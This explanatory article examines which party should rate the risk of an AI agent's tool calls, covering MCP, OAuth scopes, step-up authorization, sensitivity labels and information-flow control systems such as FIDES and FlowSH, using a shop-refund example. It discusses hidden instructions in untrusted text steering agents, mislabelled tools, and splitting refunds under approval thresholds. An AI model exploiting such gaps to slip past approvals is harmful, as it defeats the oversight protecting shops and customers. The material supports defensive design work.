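# Who should declare the risk level of actions an AI agent can take

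## The points at which an agent's action can be rated

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a named function, such as one that issues a refund or deletes a file. Some calls do damage that can't be undone, so developers try to sort calls by risk level before they run. Harmless calls run at once, doubtful ones wait for a person's approval, and a few never run. Any of several parties between the agent and the thing it acts on could rate the action's risk, but they differ in what they know about the action and in their power to stop it.

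### The path of a tool call

Suppose an employee of an online shop tells the shop's AI support agent to "sort out the complaint about order 4417". The agent reads the customer's file, which is labelled Confidential. It calls a tool to refund either 40 or 4,000 euros, then emails the customer. The shop did not build most of the software involved. A payment company runs the refund service, and an outside developer wrote the tool that connects agents to it.

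Connections of this sort commonly use MCP, the Model Context Protocol. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits when the Model Context Protocol (2026) released its current version in July. In MCP the host is the application the employee works in; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A tool server is a program that offers tools and carries out the calls. The host talks to each tool server through a separate connector, the client. For the refund, the exchange that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification lays down goes roughly like this:

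1. The host requests a list of tools from the tool server. Each entry has a name, a description, a schema of the arguments the tool accepts and, if the publisher filled them in, annotations about its behaviour.
2. The host gives the model this list along with the employee's instruction. The model picks the refund tool and fills in the arguments: order 4417 and an amount.
3. The host receives the proposed call. Nothing has happened to the money yet, and the host can forward the call, drop it or show it to the employee.
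4. The client sends the call to the tool server. The server checks the arguments and turns them into a request to the payment company's API, the interface through which other programs use its service, with an access token as the credential.
5. The API checks the token and makes the refund.
6. The result travels back to the model, which chooses its next call. Here that is the email.

An organisation can also put a gateway, a relay that inspects traffic, between the client and the tool servers. Under the July version, every request over HTTP carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block all refunds without reading the message body. But a gateway that reads only the tool's name treats a refund of 40 euros the same as one of 4,000, because the amount is in the body. The publisher can mark the amount to be copied into a header as well.

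The tool server can also interrupt by replying that it needs more input. The host then asks the user, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. In MCP, such a request is called elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies elicitation and the host's own prompt as the two points at which a person can step in.

The route also determines who knows what. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) document, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs. The refund server gets an order number and an amount. Its publisher can't tell whether the customer complained about a scratched lid or a missing delivery, and can't see the Confidential file that the agent opened a moment earlier. The payment company may know about an earlier refund on the same order that the host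 doesn't know about, but it doesn't see the complaint either. The host has the full conversation but much less control over the account. It can refuse to forward a call, but that doesn't stop another program that holds the same token.

### Declaring, deciding and enforcing

"Setting the risk level" usually covers three acts. Someone declares that an action, such as a refund of 4,000 euros, is high-risk. Someone decides what follows from that, for instance that high-risk calls need a manager's approval. Software then enforces the decision by holding the call until the manager has answered.

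One team can rate an agent's actions, set the policy for each rating and enforce it, all within its own application. For example, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, and to use the ratings to trigger a pause for further checks or a handover to a person. It lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable.

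Access-control standards separate the last two points. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) distinguishes a policy decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead, from a policy enforcement point, which asks for that decision and enforces it. Each query specifies a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource and, optionally, the surrounding context. The decision is yes or no, and a refusal can include an instruction for step-up authentication, meaning that the user must prove their identity again by a stronger method before the request can succeed. If an individual evaluation fails with an error, the decision defaults to no. The standard has no dedicated field for a risk level, so a rating must either be passed as an extra property of the action or resource or remain implicit in the policy.

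*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, connects this machinery to MCP. The tool's definition includes a mapping from the call's arguments to the policy question. In the draft's example, an agent calls a tool named get_customer with a customer number and a case number. The gateway combines these with the access token and queries a policy service to check whether Alice, acting through this agent, may use get_customer on this customer for this case. The publisher declares what the call touches, the policy service decides whether to allow it, and the gateway or the tool server enforces the decision. The same mapping on the refund tool could include the amount, so the shop could set its threshold at, say, 100 euros.

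Confusing labelling an action's risk with setting the policy for it or enforcing that policy leads people to trust a label to block the action. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. It classes tool annotations as hints, since a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. The distinction also helps after an accident, because a different party is responsible for each kind of fault. If a 4,000-euro refund goes out without anyone reviewing it, the label may have been wrong, the policy may have been too lax despite a correct label, or both may have been fine but nothing in the path could hold the call.

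### What a risk level measures

The most basic test is whether the call changes anything. The refund and the email do, but reading the customer's file does not. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring losses that agents cause, gives every read a weight of zero, reasoning that a claimable loss begins only where an action can change something outside the agent. That is probably sensible for an insurer, but not for the shop, whose file is labelled because the agent can put anything it reads into its next email. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by how reversible they are, but the agent's access to data can raise the result, so a read-only agent can still count as a serious risk.

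These scales depend heavily on whether an action can be reversed. The insurance proposal rates a write to a version-controlled file at 0.10, a sent email at 0.80 and a committed financial transaction at 0.90. These are defaults, and a deployer should override them where backups or approval workflows make them inaccurate. This affects who should do the rating, because the developer of a delete tool cannot know whether the deployer keeps backups. The scale also seems to measure something besides reversibility, since a deletion with a restore path scores 0.70, while writing to an unversioned file, which may leave nothing to restore, scores 0.60. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents behave under risk, distinguishes restoring the data from undoing the consequences in the world.

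An action usually carries more risk once it reaches someone outside the organization. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which concerns when a small model should hand a step over to a larger one, sorts calls into four tiers. It puts an unsent draft email in the second-lowest tier and an email to an outside recipient one tier higher. Each call is rated with its arguments, so calls to the same tool can fall in different tiers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) illustrates the risk of reaching outsiders with a company that withdraws an offer after the supplier has already acted on it. The withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. Similarly, a customer could act on an email that wrongly promises them 4,000 euros before the company retracts it.

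The other usual factors are sensitivity, money and authority. AURA-Eval contrasts operational logs with protected health records, and a $500 transfer with a $500,000 one. Authority is easier to overlook. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for attacks on agents, includes a test of whether an action gives another party standing access. Sharing the customer's file through a permanent link moves no money, but the outsider can keep opening the file until the shop revokes the link.

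AURA-Eval also counts oversight, the chance to intercept an action before it takes effect. That works for testing agents but is awkward when the rating is supposed to determine how much oversight the action gets.

Applied to the complaint about order 4417, the main measures come out as follows.

| Call | Changes anything? | Can the shop undo it? | Who outside is affected? | Sensitive data? | Money |
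|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's file | No | Nothing to undo | Nobody yet | Yes, Confidential | None |
| Refund 40 euros | Yes | Only if the customer pays it back | The customer | Little | 40 euros |
| Refund 4,000 euros | Yes | Only if the customer pays it back | The customer | Little | 4,000 euros |
| Email the customer | Yes | No | The customer, or a stranger if the address is wrong | Depends on the text | None, unless it promises some |

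These columns do not add up to one scale. Deleting a file is idempotent, meaning that sending the same call twice does no more harm than sending it once, but the deletion may be permanent. A refund can be reversed if the customer returns the money, but a second identical call pays out again. Trofimov and Novikov describe how a company can pay an invoice twice this way. The payment succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the software tries again. Deletion is therefore the safer call for a host to repeat after a timeout. But when deciding which call needs a person's approval, the shop would probably worry more about losing a file for good than about 40 euros.

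Trofimov and Novikov track five properties: whether a call can be repeated without further effect (idempotence), whether a later action can reverse the effect, when the effect becomes visible outside and who controls that, whether the same call always has the same effect, and whether two calls give the same result in either order. They find these "not reducible to a single reversible/irreversible scale". For example, additions to a counter can happen in any order but must not be repeated, while a deletion can be repeated safely but its order matters.

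The measures give only a partial order. One action is clearly riskier than another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. By this rule, the 4,000-euro refund is riskier than the 40-euro refund. The 40-euro refund and the reading of the Confidential file cannot be ranked until someone decides how much confidentiality is worth in euros. Any single score depends on such a judgement. The insurance proposal states its judgements as explicit weights, which vary by field. In finance, it gives half the weight to attribution, because disputes over claims and regulatory responsibility dominate there. For coding tasks, it emphasises how far the damage can spread.

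A host, though, can only run a call, hold it for approval or refuse it, so somebody has to combine the measures into a single rating. Yao and colleagues needed a yes-or-no rating for their study of MCP software, and counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could permanently delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run any command at all. The refund tool is destructive by that test, whatever the amount. Applying the test took judgement even with a written guide. Two language models gave the same answer on destructiveness for 89% of the tools, compared with 95% on what kind of confirmation a tool required. Human annotators overruled the models on destructiveness only when the models had flagged something the annotators considered reversible or harmless.

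Some tools can't be given a single rating. Unlike a refund tool, which does one thing, a tool that runs any command on a computer is as dangerous as the command it runs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, separates narrow tools from general-purpose ones that can act in unconstrained environments, and finds that the general-purpose ones widen an agent's reach the most.

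### Who claims the rating

Whoever declares the level therefore also chooses which factors count and how much, and four parties have a claim to that role. The service owner, here the payment company, is responsible for the resource and can refuse a call whatever the agent's software does. It can limit access with scopes, the named permissions on an access token, and require a fresh login. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the shop. Its claim is that the data and the money are its own and only it knows what a Confidential file or a 4,000-euro refund means to the business. The tool publisher knows what the code does and can record that in tool annotations. The fourth party is on the agent's side. It is either the host or an action classifier (a model that judges each proposed call), and it has access to both the refund and the complaint that prompted it.

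Calling the payment company the "resource owner" would be misleading, because the term already has another meaning in OAuth, the standard that MCP's authorization relies on. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the resource owner as whoever can grant access to a protected resource, often the end-user, and the resource server as the machine that hosts the resource and accepts the token. In the refund case, the shop is the resource owner because it can grant access to its own payment account, and the payment company runs the resource server.

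One company can be more than one of the four parties. A payment company may publish its own tool server, and a shop with enough programmers may write both the host and the tools. Trofimov and Novikov observe that a team that builds the agent and tools together can declare the properties of each operation as it builds them. Rating an action becomes difficult when the tool comes from an unknown developer and the host has only the information the shared interface carries.

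## The service owner sets the level through permissions and renewed login

The payment company in the refund case is in a better position to set the risk level than the host, which relies on a stranger's description of the tool. The company wrote the refund operation and knows what each call does. Every refund also has to pass through its API, so the company can block a refund even if the host ignores the tool's label, the model misreads the complaint or an attacker hides instructions in the customer's message.

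The payment company also has records of refunds from every program the shop uses, which no single host has, so it can notice the twentieth refund to the same card in an hour. Companies of this kind also often pay for their own mistakes. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer's payment provider does not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A developer who gives away a tool server and mislabels its refund tool usually has much less to lose.

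### Scopes and how owners rank them

The service owner sets the level mainly through scopes, which are named permissions. When the shop connects its agent, someone at the shop approves scopes on a consent page shown by an authorization server, which then issues an access token carrying those scopes. The API compares them with the scopes each operation requires. Suppose the payment company defines payments:read for looking up orders and refunds:write for making refunds. An agent with only payments:read can look up order 4417 but can't refund it.

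Scope names mean little outside the service that defines them. RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for presenting OAuth tokens, lets each authorization server define its own scope values, and there is no central registry. A host connected to fifty services therefore can't infer risk levels from scope names. One company's refunds:write may cover the same operations as another's payments.manage, and neither name indicates how risky those operations are.

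Some owners do rank their permissions. Google sorts the permissions that apps can request for user data, called scopes, into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. Developers who want a sensitive scope must pass a review of their app, and a restricted scope can also require an outside security assessment. In Gmail, permission to send mail is sensitive, while permission to read it is restricted. This reverses the order in the insurance proposal described earlier, because Google has to worry that an app with read access could copy an entire mailbox. The ranking determines how closely Google vets the developer, but it doesn't make Google hold individual emails for approval.

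Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, gives every action in its permission system one of five access levels: List, Read, Write, Tagging or Permissions management. Permissions management is for actions that change who has access. Write is much broader and covers both storing a file and deleting one. The levels are a guide for customers who write access policies. AWS enforces the actions that a policy names, so the access level does not stop a deletion that a customer has allowed by mistake.

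Scopes can also limit which tools the model is offered. GitHub (2026) introduced scope filtering in its MCP server, so the available tools depend on the token's scopes. This keeps a model from making calls that the service would refuse.

### Step-up authorization, message by message

An agent that starts with few permissions needs a way to ask for more. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent in its November 2025 version, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of July 2026 contains the current rules. Suppose the payment company runs the tool server itself, and the shop's agent has connected with payments:read only. The refund then proceeds as follows:

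1. The client sends the refund call for order 4417 with its token.
2. The server finds that the token lacks refunds:write and refuses. Its reply has the status code 403 and a header that names the missing scope:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

3. The client combines the scopes it requested earlier with the one in the refusal, which gives payments:read and refunds:write.
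4. The client opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser and requests the combined list. The employee approves it or doesn't.
5. If the employee approves, the authorization server issues a new token and the client repeats the refund call.
6. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

The error code and the 403 status come from RFC 6750, which makes it optional to name the missing scope. MCP recommends that the server name it and list every scope the operation needs in one response, so that the employee doesn't face one consent page after another.

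Step-up authorization requires a person to approve the first call of a given kind, then allows later calls of that kind for as long as the permission lasts. If the refund scope doesn't specify an amount, the employee approves refunds in general. After a first refund of 40 euros, the agent can use the same token an hour later to send one for 4,000 euros without further approval.

The payment company can make each permission cover a narrower kind of action. MCP allows a server to determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so refunds above 100 euros could need a separate scope, refunds:large. The server would then refuse the 4,000-euro refund until the user approved that scope on a consent page, but the next large refund would still go through without a new request for consent.

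SamMorrowDrums (2025), a developer working on GitHub's MCP server, ran into the same problem with reading. One tool can read both public and private repositories. If it has a single scope, that scope must cover private repositories, so a user who wants only public data has to grant far more access than the task needs. SamMorrowDrums called this "currently not solvable". Scopes that depend on the tool call's arguments would solve it in principle, but server authors need software that supports them. pcarleton, in *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, reported that MCP's development kits gave server authors no convenient way to trigger these refusals. In March, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed a fix for the TypeScript kit in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*. It has authors declare scopes for each tool, which is simpler but still puts public and private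 repositories under the same scope.

An agent can connect with its own credentials instead of acting for a user, which leaves no employee to ask. In that case, MCP lets the client either attempt step-up authorization or give up immediately. If the client makes the attempt, the authorization server may grant the wider scope under a standing policy, without anyone reviewing the refund.

### Client failures in 2026

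Step-up authorization works only if the client handles it correctly, and in early 2026 many clients did not. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test at WunderGraph, a company that makes API software, using an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The client connected with the read scope for employee records and read them successfully. When it tried to change one, the server required the write scope. The client requested that scope alone, so its new token no longer allowed reading. The next read failed, the client requested the read scope alone, and the browser opened consent pages in an endless loop.

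The immediate cause was a line of code that replaced the list of scopes instead of adding to it. The specification also contributed, because under it servers were then expected to repeat the client's existing scopes in every refusal, whereas under RFC 6750 a refusal lists only the scopes the requested resource needs. WunderGraph's server followed RFC 6750. The company then added a setting that merges in the old scopes for clients that would otherwise lose them.

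MCP's maintainers settled the matter with SEP-2350, a proposal to change the protocol. The server now has to list only what the operation needs, and the client keeps track of the rest. Soormally had asked for this rule, and the July 2026 specification includes it. koic (2026) merged the corresponding change into MCP's Ruby kit in June.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a different problem. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026) reported in February that Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to grant the missing permission, so the user had to log out and consent again. The person who replied offered to pass the report on but had trouble finding a server to test it with, because all the servers they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. This is one person's experience, but it is probably a bigger problem for the service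 owner's case than the bug, because a server that grants every permission at the start leaves none for the user to approve later.

Support has since become more common but is still uneven. In April 2026, WunderGraph warned in its documentation that most MCP clients, including the coding agent Claude Code, did not yet support step-up. Anthropic's documentation for connector developers now says that Claude asks the user to consent again when a scope is missing, and that any other 403 reply ends the call with an error. If a server omits the error code, the user therefore never reaches the consent page.

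According to a question on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, OpenAI's kit for building apps also differs from MCP in where the server puts a request for more permission. The kit puts it in the tool's result and MCP puts it in the 403 reply, so a server author who wants to support both has to handle two formats.

These failures are safe in that the refund doesn't go through. But they give developers a reason to request every scope at the start, and then the service never refuses the agent for lacking one.

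### Asking for a fresh login

A token can have the right scope even if the user last logged in days ago. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9470, defines a separate refusal for this case. Step-up authentication is easy to confuse with step-up authorization, but it requires the user to prove their identity again and gives the agent no new permission.

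One of their examples is close to the refund case. A shopping API requires a stronger login when a purchase exceeds a threshold, and the API works out that threshold itself, by logic that the authorization server doesn't know. The payment company could do the same for refunds. When the agent requests 4,000 euros, the API replies with status 401 and the error insufficient_user_authentication. It can add two parameters:

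- max_age gives the longest acceptable time since the user last actively logged in, in seconds. A value of 300 means five minutes.
- acr_values lists the acceptable kinds of login, in order of preference. A value might stand for a login with a security key.

The client passes these to the authorization server, the employee logs in again, and the new token records when and how they logged in. The API checks that record before it makes the refund. If the employee can't log in by the required method, the authorization server should return an error. Otherwise the client could keep requesting tokens that the API rejects.

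The recorded login time is especially useful with agents, which can keep working long after the user has left. A client can renew its token without the user, but renewal doesn't change the login time. The API can therefore detect that a token issued a minute ago is based on a login from Monday.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted RFC 9470. The July 2026 specification doesn't include it in its list of standards, and neither that specification nor the later draft mentions acr_values or max_age. A payment company can send the refusal anyway, but MCP's rules don't tell the client to pass these parameters on. The authorization server might then accept Monday's browser session and issue another token that fails. It would be worse if the client responded by requesting wider scopes, because the agent would gain permissions without any proof that the employee is present.

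Service owners can add such checks outside MCP. GitHub now lets enterprise customers require a new login or a second factor before members take high-impact actions. A tool server can also use elicitation to send the user to a web page that performs the check. But a new login proves only that the employee is present. Unless the page also shows the refund, the employee may log in without knowing that this allows a refund of 4,000 euros.

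### Approval for a particular amount

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, address the missing amount. Scopes can express read access to a profile, they argue, but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a field called authorization_details, in which the client describes the permission it wants. For the smaller refund, it might contain:

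```
[{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "4417",
  "amount": "40.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

Only the type field is required, and the API's designers decide what else each type contains. The authorization server uses the details to ask the employee for consent, then makes the approved version available to the API. The API checks calls against it and can refuse if the agent requests 4,000 euros with this token. This suits the refund case much better than a plain scope, because a model that misreads the complaint still can't refund more than the approved amount.

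If a client lists the actions read and write in a single object along with the data types contacts and photos, it requests all four combinations, so a client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another, because each API defines its own fields. A host therefore can't rank these permissions by itself, just as it can't rank scopes.

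Another gap concerned the refusal. Dmitry (2025), in *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope*, noted on the IETF's mailing list that an API had no way to communicate which details it required. An AI agent that connects to unfamiliar services needs exactly this. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, proposes a solution in a draft that the IETF's OAuth working group published in August. The API's refusal would contain the details that the client must get approved, ready to copy into its request. With this draft, an API has three different ways to turn down the 4,000-euro refund:

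| What the token lacks | Error in the reply | What the employee is asked to do | In MCP's July 2026 specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient scope | 403, insufficient_scope | Allow refunds in general | Yes |
| A recent or strong enough login | 401, insufficient_user_authentication | Log in again | No |
| Approval of the details | 401, insufficient_authorization (draft) | Allow 4,000 euros for order 4417 | No |

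The last row is the most useful for refunds, but its error code is not yet part of a finished standard. Slides from an IETF meeting list an MCP proposal, SEP-2643, as one sign of interest in the new draft, so MCP may eventually adopt it.

Approving an amount doesn't by itself prevent a double payment, because a token obtained under Zehavi's draft can be valid for more than one call. In one of the draft's examples, a token for recurring debits of up to 100 dollars also permits a debit of 80 dollars. If the shop's client repeated a 40-euro refund after a timeout, a reusable token could allow both payments. The payment company would have to make the approval valid for one refund only, or recognise the repeated request.

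EU payment law already works similarly. Since 2019, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has let providers skip strong authentication, normally a check of two independent factors, for remote payments of up to 30 euros. The exemption ends when the payments since the last full check exceed either 100 euros in total or five in number. Providers with low fraud rates can exempt larger payments, up to 500 euros. For remote payments that need the full check, the customer must see the amount and the payee. The check produces a code that works only once and becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

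These rules protect people who make payments, so they may not apply to a shop's refunds, but the payment company could copy them. With the same 30-euro limit, both refunds on order 4417 would need approval. The limit on the total would also stop an agent from avoiding the threshold by splitting 4,000 euros into 25-euro refunds. The payment company is well placed to keep that running total, because the refunds may come from several programs.

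### Tool servers that the owner does not run

In the sequence above, the payment company was assumed to run the tool server. An outside developer wrote the shop's tool server, which makes the service owner's refusal less useful. MCP forbids a tool server to pass the client's token on to another service, so the server needs a separate token for the payment company's API. If the API refuses the refund because that token lacks a scope, the refusal goes only to the tool server. Unless the developer has written code to turn it into a request the host can handle, the model may just get an error message. The refund is then blocked without the employee getting a chance to approve it.

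Local tool servers, which run on the user's own computer, usually exchange messages with the host through standard input and output (stdio). Under MCP, servers using stdio should take their credentials from the environment, such as an access key in a settings file, instead of using MCP's authorization flow. The payment company's API still checks the key and can refuse the call. But the host gets no standard 403 reply from the tool server, so step-up authorization never begins. If the key has wide permissions, as keys created for convenience often do, the API will refuse few calls.

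Developers can improve on this without a change to MCP. In June, SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *OAuth for stdio*, began a series of four changes to replace the key prepared in advance for GitHub's local server with a proper login. The plan includes filtering tools by scope. This helps when a local server connects to an online service, but a tool that deletes files from the employee's laptop doesn't connect to one. The nearest equivalent there is the operating system's file permissions, which normally let a program delete whatever the user can delete.

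### What the service owner does not know

Even a payment company that runs its own tool server and binds every approval to an amount doesn't know why the customer complained. It can compare the refund with the price of order 4417 and refuse to pay back more than the customer paid, which would catch a misplaced decimal point. But if the order did cost 4,000 euros and the complaint was about a scratched lid, a full refund would pass the check.

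A defender of the service owner's role can reply that the company doesn't need to know the reason for the refund if its consent page asks an employee who has read the complaint. But this employee told the agent to "sort out" the complaint, probably to avoid reading it, and the consent page shows only an amount and an order number. The employee may well approve a refund that the complaint doesn't justify.

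The problem is harder when the risk comes from a combination of services. The shop's mail provider can require a scope for sending email, and even a new login for messages to outsiders, but these controls don't detect that the agent copied the text from a Confidential file in another system a moment earlier. The permissions to read the file and send the email may both be reasonable, and neither service can detect that the agent is using them together. The file's sensitivity label signals the risk, and that label comes from the shop.

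## The deploying organisation sets the level through data labels and central policy

A refund of 4,000 euros may be ordinary for a furniture dealer and ruinous for a shop that sells phone cases. The payment company receives the same API call from both. It could estimate the difference from past sales, but it can't know that the customer has already hired a lawyer, or that the shop needs the money for wages on Friday. The argument for letting the deployer set the risk level is that nobody outside the business has facts like these.

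The harm an email can do depends on who reads it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on tracking the data that agents handle, gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. A reply giving Marco the figures would be a leak, but if Priya had copied him in on the preview, the same reply would be fine. The mail tool and its permissions are the same in both cases. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, even the word "external" can mean anything outside the company network or anything outside one computer, depending on where the tool server runs.

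The shop also bears much of the loss. It pays the refund, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for a leak.

### Sensitivity labels and the rights attached to them

Many companies already rate their data, though they began doing so with human readers in mind. A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, Confidential. In Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools that covers Microsoft's Office products, an administrator creates the labels and ranks them, for instance from Public through General and Confidential to Highly Confidential.

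According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, an employee can choose a file's label, software can apply one when it detects sensitive content, or the administrator can set a default for unlabelled files. The label stays in the file's metadata as plain text, so it travels with the file and other companies' programs can read it. An employee who replaces a label with a lower one must normally give a reason, which the administrator can look up.

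A label can be purely informative. To restrict anything, the administrator has to attach protection to it, usually encryption that grants each reader certain rights. The important ones for an assistant are VIEW, the right to open the file, and EXTRACT, the right to copy text out of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office, works with the rights of the employee who is asking. Microsoft documents how it treats protected files:

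| Protection on the file | What Copilot does for an employee who can open it |
|---|---|
| A label alone | Can summarise the file |
| Encryption that grants VIEW but not EXTRACT | Doesn't summarise the file, but can link to it |
| A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that covers the label | Doesn't summarise the file, but can link to it |
| Double Key Encryption, meant for the most sensitive data | Can't access the file |

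Another setting stops Office from sending a file's content to Copilot and similar services. Administrators can access it only through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check a file's usage rights and the DLP rules before telling the legal department that Copilot can't read it, because the words "Highly Confidential" don't block anything.

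### From the Confidential file to the outgoing email

An agent reads files and then writes new text, which needs a label too. The usual rule is that an output takes the highest label among its inputs:

```
label(output) = max( label(input 1), ..., label(input n) )
```

Microsoft applies this rule in Copilot Cowork, its agent for long tasks that span several applications. If Cowork writes a Word document from a General file and a Confidential one, the document is labelled Confidential. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot write a report from an invented Highly Confidential conversation about a company takeover. The report received the same label, although nobody had chosen one for it. Kusenberg points out that such a label is based on where the text came from, not on a new assessment of its contents.

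Researchers who apply the rule to agents usually add a second label, for trust. Text that an outsider could have written is untrusted, and anything the agent derives from it is untrusted as well. For order 4417, the labels on everything the agent has read so far develop like this:

| Step | Confidentiality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The employee gives the instruction | General | Trusted |
| The agent reads the complaint | General | Untrusted |
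| The agent reads the customer's file | Confidential | Untrusted |
| The agent proposes a refund | Confidential | Untrusted |
| The agent writes the email | Confidential | Untrusted |

If the shop forbids agents to send Confidential text to outsiders without approval, the software holds the email, even if its only text is "Your refund is on its way". If the shop also requires approval for any payment that untrusted text could have influenced, the software holds the refund too, whether it is 40 euros or 4,000. Holding the refund is useful if the complaint contains hidden instructions.

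A more precise confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If the complaint has the readers {staff, customer} and the file contains internal notes that only staff may read, the email gets the label

```
{staff, customer} ∩ {staff} = {staff}
```

and the agent can't send it to the customer by itself. If the file holds only the customer's own details, the shop can list the customer as a reader and the email goes out. A mistyped address still fails the check, because the stranger is on neither list. The single word Confidential can't separate these cases, but somebody has to keep the lists accurate, which takes much more work than choosing a word from a menu.

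Purview's version of the rule is also looser than the formula. In Cowork, an employee who finds an inherited label inconvenient can replace it. Developers who build their own agents may not apply the rule at all. Microsoft warns in its guidance that without explicit requirements, each team decides what label an agent's output should have.

### FIDES and its successors

In FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, software outside the model tracks data labels and checks them before every tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two main policies. A consequential action may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Because the model has no part in the check, a hidden instruction that fools it doesn't change the check's result.

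One untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted, so the agent soon can't do anything without approval. FIDES therefore stores a tool's result in a variable if the result would raise the conversation's label, and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second, isolated model with no tools process the contents.

In the refund case, the main model would never receive the complaint. It could have the isolated model return a yes or no on whether the customer reports a damaged item, then take the price from the shop's own order record. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because an attacker can do little with one bit. A customer who lies about the damage would still get a refund, because the labels track who wrote the complaint and can't establish whether it is true.

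Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some versions of which contain hidden instructions. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent built on the model GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. So the policy checks provide the security, and hiding the data mainly keeps the agent useful. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack shows how much usefulness the checks cost:

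| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Better models narrow the gap. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model wouldn't solve a problem with the security result. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a shop doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. The zero therefore shows that the software enforces correct labels, but it doesn't show whether a shop would get the labels right.

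Two systems from 2026 try to reduce the number of approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask a person to vouch for a document. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the employee vouches for the email once instead of approving ten calls. With the model o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed and FIDES about 37, at similar completion rates. However, an employee who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction lets that instruction influence all ten calls.

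The other system, *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), covers shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command touches. File changes are held back until the command has finished and the labels pass the check, but a forbidden network request is blocked before it is sent, because it can't be recalled afterwards. FLOWSH also stores each label with its file, so a file the agent wrote from confidential data is still labelled confidential days later.

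On 17 kinds of office task with the model GPT-6.2 Sol, FlowSH asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked about every call it couldn't guarantee was safe. FlowSH completed 88% of the runs and the sandbox completed 96%. With nobody available to approve anything, FlowSH blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 59% of the runs. It also took 17 to 34% longer than the permissive sandbox.

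The need for approval varied widely between kinds of task. Runs that used only trusted data needed no approvals, while runs that mixed untrusted and confidential data needed about 2.5 per completed task, and only 6 of 27 of these succeeded without a person. The complaint about order 4417 belongs in this second group, as does most customer service, so labels would prevent fewer interruptions for the shop than one would expect from the averages.

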